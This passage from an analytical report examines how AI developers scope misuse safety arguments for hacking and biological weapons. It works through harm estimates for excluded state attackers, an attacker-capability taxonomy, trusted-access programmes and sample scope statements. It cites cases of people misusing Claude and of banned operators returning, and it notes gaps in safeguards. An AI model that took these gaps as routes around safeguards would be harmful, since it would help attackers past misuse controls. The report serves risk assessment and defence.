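| Biology: states | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 50 |

In this example, states account for 300 of the 520 units of added harm from hacking, or 58%. A cyber safety argument that excluded them would leave out most of the harm. In biology, they account for only 50 of the 350 units, or 14%, so excluding them looks much more reasonable.

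Suppose that safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from the attackers the argument covers but have no effect on states. The covered harm from hacking falls from 220 units to 22, while the 300 units from states remain, so states cause 93% of the remaining harm. In biology, the covered harm falls from 300 units to 30, and the 50 units from states make up 63% of the remaining 80.

| Example | Total before safeguards | Total after safeguards | States' share before | States' share after |
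|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 520 | 322 | 58% | 93% |
| Biology | 350 | 80 | 14% | 63% |
| Biology, with ten times as many state attempts | 800 | 530 | 63% | 94% |

The developer could truthfully say in each case that its safeguards prevent 90% of the harm they cover, but total harm falls by only 38% in hacking and by 77% in biology. If the highest acceptable harm were 100 units, cyber harm would be within that limit if the developer counted only novices and criminals, but would far exceed it if the developer also counted states.

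An exclusion that looks small at first can therefore become the largest part of the risk once the safeguards work. If the excluded class causes a share s of the harm, and safeguards remove a fraction c of the rest, its share of the remaining harm is:

s ÷ (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

If safeguards remove 90% of the harm from the attackers a safety argument covers, any excluded class that started with more than about 9% of the total harm will account for more than half of what remains. If the safeguards remove 99%, a starting share of 1% is enough. A developer therefore has to examine the attackers it left out more carefully as its protection against novices improves.

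The four grounds differ in whether they justify reducing the 300 units in the cyber example. If the developer had good evidence that states gained almost nothing, or almost never tried, that figure would be much too high and the developer could reduce it. All 300 units remain if the developer merely cannot stop states, or believes that a government should.

### How much do the guesses matter?

The cyber result does not depend much on the exact figures. If the harm from states were ten times lower than estimated, states would account for only 12% of the total harm before safeguards, but still 58% of the harm that remains afterwards.

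The biological result is much more sensitive to the estimated number of attempts. With a tenth as many attempts, states would cause less than 2% of the harm before safeguards and 14% afterwards. With ten times as many, they would cause 63% before and 94% afterwards. A developer could therefore reasonably leave states out at the low estimate, but they would account for most of the risk at the high one.

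The example also assumes that safeguards don't reduce harm from states, but filters usually apply to every user of a product. If they prevented half of the harm from states, states' share of the biological residual would fall from 63% to 45%. The assumed 90% reduction for everyone else may be too optimistic, given gaps like the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms. If safeguards removed only half of the covered harm, states would cause 25% of what was left, but the total would be 200 units instead of 80. A low share for states can therefore mean that safeguards against other attackers are weak.

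A real estimate would need more rows. Murray and colleagues divide cyber risk by attacker, target and method of attack. A state that spies on a ministry may do far less damage than one that attacks a power grid. In biology, a toxin and a contagious virus would also need separate estimates.

More detailed rows would not help count secret attempts. Suppose outsiders discover 5% of attempts, and an analyst initially thinks states are equally likely to make one attempt a year or one every ten years. The chance that outsiders would discover none in a decade is 61% at the higher rate and 95% at the lower rate. Ten years without a discovery would therefore reduce the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 39%.

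## How should a misuse argument be written for each domain?

A developer that leaves state actors out of a safety argument has to say who counts as a state actor. It can define them by identity, excluding anyone who works for a government, or by capability, excluding anyone with more than a certain amount of skill, money, time and equipment.

One of the weapons cases in Anthropic's September report shows why it can be hard to define attackers by identity. A small team with ties to a Russian university used Claude to develop attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team said it was funded by Russia's Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were freelancers, not a state entity. If a safety argument excluded "state actors", whether it covered this team could depend on that unverified claim. A limit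 on staff, money and equipment would at least be based on things that affect what the team can do.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang's taxonomy describes attackers by capability alone. It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers, and a completed profile does not mention who the attacker is or works for. This is how he fills it in for two invented attackers, the criminal group of five and the radicalised graduate student in microbiology:

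| Attribute | What it describes | Criminal group (hacking) | Graduate student (biology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using and modifying AI systems | Tier 3 of 5: builds software around models | Tier 2 of 5: runs and controls their own copy of a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in hacking or biology before any help from AI | Tier 2 of 5: knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Tier 3 of 5: has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
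| Organisational capacity | Number of people and how they divide the work | Tier 2 of 5: a few people with an informal leader | Tier 1 of 5: works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | Tier 3 of 4: has its own purpose-built infrastructure | Tier 2 of 4: has access through an institution |
| Financial capacity | Money available to spend | Tier 3 of 5: $50,000 to $1 million | Tier 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
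| Time horizon | Time spent on the attack, including preparation | Tier 2 of 5: a day to a week | Tier 4 of 5: one to six months |

These tiers are much clearer than words like "well-resourced", but assigning attackers to them still requires judgement. Zhang describes the student as having little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits tier 1 for technical sophistication better than tier 2. The criminals rent their infrastructure, whereas tier 3 is for attackers who own and control theirs. Two companies using the taxonomy would probably disagree about some attackers too, though readers could see exactly where.

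The scale is also coarse at the top, where the strongest states fall. The highest tiers start at 100 people, $10 million and six months. A seven-month criminal campaign would therefore get the same tier for time as the decades-long Soviet biological weapons programme. Zhang calls the top financial tier a preliminary attempt, because there is little data on such expensive operations. A developer that wanted to exclude only the most capable states would need to add higher tiers.

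### Is capability the better boundary?

AI has made the sophistication of an attack a poor guide to the attacker's resources. In the study of 832 banned accounts, skill was only weakly related to risk, and the median account used 16 attack techniques. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago, using that many might have suggested a mature, well-resourced operation. A safety argument that excluded "sophisticated attacks" could now leave out the lone activist who attacked 42 organisations.

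The boundary therefore has to describe what attackers have before they use the model. Zhang defines domain knowledge this way but defines technical sophistication as skill with AI itself, and attackers can now download much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build. Limits on money, facilities and time are more stable, because a chatbot can't give someone a high-containment laboratory or pay a team's salaries for years. A developer would have to review limits on staff numbers often, because AI agents already do work that used to require several people.

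Capability is the better boundary if the developer defines it this way, but it is not enough to estimate harm. Two hacking groups could have the same six tiers while one wants payment cards and the other wants the designs of a country's military drones. A model might help both equally, but the harm from a successful attack would be very different. Knowing whom a group works for helps a developer estimate what it will attack and how often.

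An attacker's identity also helps to predict how long they will keep trying. Zhang bases his time tiers partly on figures from the security company Mandiant for how long intruders were inside networks before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, but about 12% of intruders had been there for more than six months. These figures do not measure how long an attacker would persist after a failure. A criminal who meets strong defences can usually choose another victim, whereas a spy with orders to read a particular ministry's mail has to keep trying.

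Private groups can be persistent too. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was using Claude again within days of a ban, presumably because it had customers to serve. A developer should therefore decide which attackers its argument covers based on their capability, then use what it knows about their identity and motives to estimate how often they will try and how much harm they would do.

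### Filters and investigations

Content classifiers work best when the subject of a request alone shows that it is dangerous. This is often the case when a novice wants to make a known biological weapon, because the novice has to ask for the parts of the process that a classifier can recognise. The toxin researchers' requests looked like drug development, so their subject was not enough to show the danger.

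*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing which biology requests a model refuses, recommends that developers refuse the most dangerous content to almost everyone and remove it from training data. Developers could open a second category to verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work, and leave the rest open to all. Even verified scientists would face restrictions on content about certain especially dangerous agents.

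Some misuse is visible only across many requests. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses and disguise their destination. Anthropic notes that each request, such as one for a price quote or a list of suppliers, seemed mundane, so investigators had to look at the account as a whole. Investigators may also need to link accounts. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the drone team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

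Developers also need to share what they find, because one company may see only part of an operation. Anthropic told other affected AI companies about the chikungunya platform, but it does not report what those companies found or did, so it is unclear how much the sharing helped.

Biology offers one more place to stop an attacker, because someone who orders custom DNA has to deal with a supplier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that suppliers verify their customers and compare orders with one another. But it reports that some orders escape screening, and that no binding rules require verification for DNA synthesis or access to AI models. A developer can count DNA screening in its safety argument only if it has evidence that the screening works against the attackers the argument covers.

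### Trusted access for hacking

A trusted-access programme gives approved users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Anthropic prohibits hacking work with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. By default, it also blocks work that defenders do, such as testing whether a software flaw is exploitable, but defenders can apply to have these restrictions adjusted.

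As of 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious programs and checking software flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
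| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals must provide government-issued photo identification, and organisations must also provide their registration details. Red teams need further evidence, such as professional accreditation or published work. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the Specialized level together. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage.

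Several rules address problems that appeared in Anthropic's misuse cases. Organisations with Defense access must replace their digital keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. That should make stolen keys less useful to attackers like the lone activist. Participants may not offer the model to their own customers without separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. These restrictions should make it harder to resell access.

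Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models do not have to. Anthropic would have much less to investigate if one of those organisations misused its access.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic launched its own programme.

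### Trusted access for biology

Anthropic offers one of its strongest models in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have different safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The public can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted-access programmes and has safeguards designed for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI has several access routes for biologists. It asks applicants to its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions, which the company assesses partly on their biosafety and security. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work.

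OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the company will sponsor access for vetted developers building tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that defenders against biological threats should get a meaningful advantage from advanced AI.

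These checks should work well against someone with no credible reason to ask for advanced biological help. They will work less well against a state weapons programme inside a real research institute, because both the weapons work and the medical research may appear to fit the institute's mission. Zhang's graduate student would also be hard to exclude, because the student does work in a university laboratory. In both cases the developer would have to rely on its own investigation of what the account does over time and on oversight within the institution, which may provide no useful oversight if it is corrupt.

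### Do these programmes work?

Neither company appears to have published results that would answer this, such as how many approved users later misused a model. The available evidence is indirect. AppSec Santa gives a first-hand account of being blocked by Anthropic in the morning and approved in the afternoon, which suggests at least one legitimate user could get access quickly. The account doesn't show how well the process would detect someone who was lying.

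Anthropic's experience with people who try to copy its models is more encouraging. Since February, it has found seven more Chinese AI companies secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. All seven targeted generally available models, and Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Restricting access may have protected those two models from people who rely on many fake accounts. This is weak evidence that it would stop a state hacking unit or weapons programme, which might need only one approved account.

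The evidence on filters and bans is mixed. Anthropic's classifiers restricted the avian influenza researcher to weak models, but its bans hardly delayed the operator of the chikungunya platform. The first case suggests that a developer can limit the help a capable user gets even if it cannot stop that user from accessing its models.

Identity checks also don't cover models that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, or about 14% of the highest-performing tools. One developer's checks can reduce the risk its own models add, but a determined biologist may still find help elsewhere.

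### Two model scope statements

A scope statement should tell readers which attackers the safety argument covers, which it excludes and why. It should also estimate the excluded risk and say what would make the developer reconsider. An imaginary developer might write this about hacking:

> This argument covers novices, skilled individuals, and any criminal, terrorist or state-linked group with fewer than 100 people, less than $10 million or less than six months for an operation. It excludes groups that exceed all three limits because we cannot reliably keep them away from a model we sell to the public. We do not claim that they gain little from it. We estimate that these groups add between $30 million and $3 billion of harm a year, which we include in our total risk. We will reconsider the exclusion if we trace a destructive attack to such a group, or find more break-ins in three months than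 we assumed for a year in our estimate.

For biological weapons that could cause an epidemic, it might write:

> This argument covers novices, skilled individuals, and any criminal, terrorist or state-linked group that lacks a trained team, a high-containment laboratory, or both. It excludes state weapons programmes and private groups that have both, because we believe they very rarely attempt such an attack. We do not claim that they gain little from the model or that our safeguards would stop them. We estimate that these excluded actors add between 5 and 500 expected deaths a year, and we include this in our total risk. We will reconsider the exclusion if our tests show that a model can replace a leading specialist, or if we or another developer find a project that includes work on releasing a biological agent.

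The figures come from the invented example in the previous section. One unit of harm is $1 million in hacking and one death in biology, and the ranges cover harm from states that is up to ten times lower or higher than in the example. The hacking range is probably too high for this statement, because the example counted every state attacker and the statement excludes the largest groups.

The statement on hacking excludes only attackers that exceed all three limits, because state attacks are common and many state-linked groups have modest resources. If exceeding one limit were enough, the argument would also exclude some large criminal groups. Zhang, for example, puts the Conti ransomware group's campaigns at between $1 million and $10 million, which is below the limit here.

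A weapons programme can stay secret for years, so the first condition for reopening the biological exclusion is a test result that the developer can obtain itself. The developer could also repeat Anthropic's 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and check whether the number of projects with potential for harmful use is rising. Toxins would need a separate statement, since making them may not require a high-containment laboratory.

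The limits also affect how the developer has to test its models. Zhang cites UK AI Security Institute research in which larger computing budgets led to more success at hacking tasks, so tests with small budgets had underestimated what attackers could do. A developer that claims to cover groups with almost $10 million can't support that claim with tests that cost a few hundred dollars.

### If developers can't tell who their users are

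One objection is that none of this is possible, because developers can't reliably tell who is using their models. The orthopoxvirus grant application came through an account that a reseller was using for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic would not have learned who wanted the application even from a perfect check of the account holder's identity.

A boundary based on capability avoids part of this problem, because the developer can say which attackers its safeguards can stop without assigning every account to a class. It can give a red team the skills, money and time listed in the scope statement and see whether the team gets past the safeguards.

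Imperfect identity checks can also be useful. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for trusted access and ten of them are attackers. If the check rejects 90% of attackers and 5% of legitimate users, it lets one attacker through and turns away about 500 legitimate users. The proportion of attackers falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 approved users. Whether that is good enough depends on what one attacker can do. In biology, where a single success could be catastrophic, the developer would still need to monitor the people it approved.

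The objection is strongest against claims about numbers. A developer that can't distinguish a state-linked user from a private one should not use its account records to claim that few states use its model.

### If the estimates are too uncertain to publish

Leaving some attackers out of the total has the same effect as estimating their harm at zero. Zero is harder to defend than a range of 5 to 500 expected deaths a year, even though a range that wide may seem useless. A precise-looking figure could mislead people, so the developer has good reason to publish a range and explain the calculation.

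Even a wide range can show whether a safety claim is justified. In the previous section's example, attackers covered by the biological safety argument cause 30 expected deaths a year after safeguards. Including the excluded attackers raises the total to between 35 and 530. If the highest acceptable total were 100, the developer could not claim to have shown that its model was safe, and readers would know that uncertainty about states was the reason.

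A developer that doesn't trust its estimate could publish a break-even figure instead. If the limit is 100 expected deaths a year and covered attackers account for 30, excluded attackers could add at most 70. In the example, each state attempt adds 500 expected deaths, because the model raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points and a success kills 10,000 people. The developer's claim would hold only if states made no more than 0.14 attempts a year, or about one every seven years. Biosecurity experts could judge whether that was plausible. The developer could give sensitive details, such as how it thinks an attack might succeed, to a government or an outside auditor instead of publishing them.

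### If developers choose convenient attackers

A developer that writes its own attacker profiles could choose attackers its safeguards already stop, or wait for its test results and then describe an attacker who would have failed those tests. Writing separate profiles for hacking and biology gives it two opportunities to do this.

Zhang proposes that developers commit to their attacker profiles in advance. In their safety policies, developers would describe the attackers they are concerned about, using all six attributes, and they would explain in each model's documentation how the tests matched those descriptions. An independent auditor would check both documents. A public registry would record each profile before the test results were known, as registries already do for experiments in economics.

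Committing to an attacker in advance would prevent a developer from changing it after seeing the results, but the developer could still choose a weak one. Zhang's auditor would check that the developer had addressed every attribute and followed its own plan, but would not necessarily judge whether the plan was reasonable. The scope statements above add protection because the developer must either cover or exclude every attacker, and must estimate the harm from those it excludes. Choosing a weaker attacker would then move more harm into the excluded total, where readers could see it. The auditor would also need to check that estimate, since the developer could otherwise understate it.

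### The case for one common profile

Some of these problems would be smaller if developers used one attacker profile for both domains. Readers would have one description to check, and a developer could not assume a strong attacker in hacking and a weak one in biology without saying so. A single profile would also suit attackers who work in both domains. For example, a state could steal a model through hacking and then give it to its biologists. A developer who wrote two separate arguments might leave this case out of both, assuming each time that the other covered it.

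Zhang also argues that test results are hard to compare unless developers describe attackers in a common way. If one company measures how much a model helps beginners and another measures how much it helps people with PhDs, their "uplift" results have different baselines. He cites a study of six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social records. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the disagreement came from differences in which attributes they assessed.

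The same attacker can be strong in one domain and weak in the other. Five skilled hackers with $50,000 could do serious damage to a company's network, but they probably wouldn't know how to grow a virus. If a single attacker profile for both domains rated them strong or weak, it would be wrong about one domain. It would also include laboratory access, which is essential in biology and almost irrelevant to hacking.

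Developers can get most of the benefits by using the same format for each domain and filling in different entries. Zhang's taxonomy allows this because companies can use the same attributes and tiers without agreeing on which attackers matter most. Theft of a model's weights should still have a single entry shared by both arguments, so that the total includes an attacker who steals the model in one domain and misuses it in the other.
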